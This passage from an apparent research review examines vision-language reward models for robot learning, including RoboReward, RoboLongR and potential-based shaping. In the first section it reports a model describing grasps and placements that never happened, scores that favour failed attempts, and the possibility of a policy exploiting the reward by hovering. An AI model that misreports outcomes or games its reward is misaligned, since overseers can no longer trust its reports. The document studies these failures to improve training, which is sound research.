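|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | The gripper slipped to one side and the drawer stayed closed | 5 |
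| Pull the drawer out | The robot opened the drawer | 2 |
| Put the toy monkey on the towel | The gripper still held the monkey above the towel | 5 |

The failed drawer attempt scored higher than the successful one, so a learner rewarded with these scores would have an incentive to stop opening the drawer. When the researchers asked the model to describe the videos, it identified the objects correctly but described a firm grasp in the first and a completed placement in the third, neither of which happened. Its description of the second ended before the drawer opened. The model seems to have described how such tasks usually go instead of what the gripper did.

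Lee and colleagues also trained real policies with rewards from three sources, given only at the end of each attempt. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, or at least 86 attempts, and each result comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B, their own model | 50% | 80% |
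| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

All three policies had the same starting point and learning method, so the difference between 10% and 75% on the monkey task is good evidence that wrong scores waste practice. The comparison is imperfect because the human judge gave only 1 or 0, while the models gave five levels. Nothing in the results suggests that the policy learned to hover to exploit the reward.

Training on failures makes the scores more accurate. Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing the videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a pepper going into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. These examples reduced the average error of the smaller of their two models from 1.45 levels to 0.85. However, the error stayed at about 0.80 on a subset of rollouts with natural failures,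 so the benefit came mostly from wider coverage of robots and instructions. The tasks were short, and the researchers left longer ones to future work.

Training on wrong scores can even make a policy worse than it was before. In the RoboLongR experiments, the cloned policies succeeded at least occasionally on 13 of the 18 tasks, and training with the LIV reward lowered success on all 13. Chen, Cao and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each attempt to run from 0 to 1, which may have contributed to the decline because even a hopeless attempt then contained a moment with full reward.

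Potential-based shaping limits this damage in principle, but Robometer's results on the LIBERO Goal suite showed that it does not always do so in a short training run. Nie and colleagues point out that a model can predict rising progress while a robot stalls or regresses, so the shaping reward is positive when it should not be.

A model could also give no score for scenes it can't score reliably, for example when the gripper hides the object. Zhang and colleagues describe benchmarks that test whether models do this, and warn that a model which always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

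### Corrections that erase good steps

RoboLongR corrects its reward model after three high-scoring failures in a row, but this correction can mislead the policy. It minimises the average squared score over every step of the failed attempts, which pushes all the scores towards zero, including those for steps the robot did well. A score of 0.9 gets three times the push of a score of 0.3.

The update uses only the three failures, without successful demonstrations to preserve the correct scores, so repeated corrections can gradually lower the scores for valid work in later attempts too. Chen, Cao and colleagues didn't measure the lost credit or the drift, but average success was still slightly higher with correction than without it.

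A more precise correction would keep the credit up to the point of failure. RoboLongR's shuffled recordings already work this way, because the program that swaps the segments determines where the first mistake is. In a real failure, someone or something has to find that point. An annotator can mark it, as in Grana's labels, but this takes more human time. Adding successful recordings to each correction would take less time and might reduce the drift, but it wouldn't identify which step failed.

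Potential-based shaping can also fail to distinguish a near miss from no attempt. If a robot lifts an object and drops it at the last step, the shaping terms add up to nearly the same total as if it had never grasped the object. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, argue that this prevents the value estimate from crediting partial success and makes training unstable. They divide the potential's range into equal levels and record each level the robot reaches, so that a late failure doesn't cancel the earlier achievement. They state that this method still preserves the best policy. However, the recorded levels no longer reflect the drop, so the robot has to learn from the rest of the reward to hold on to the object.
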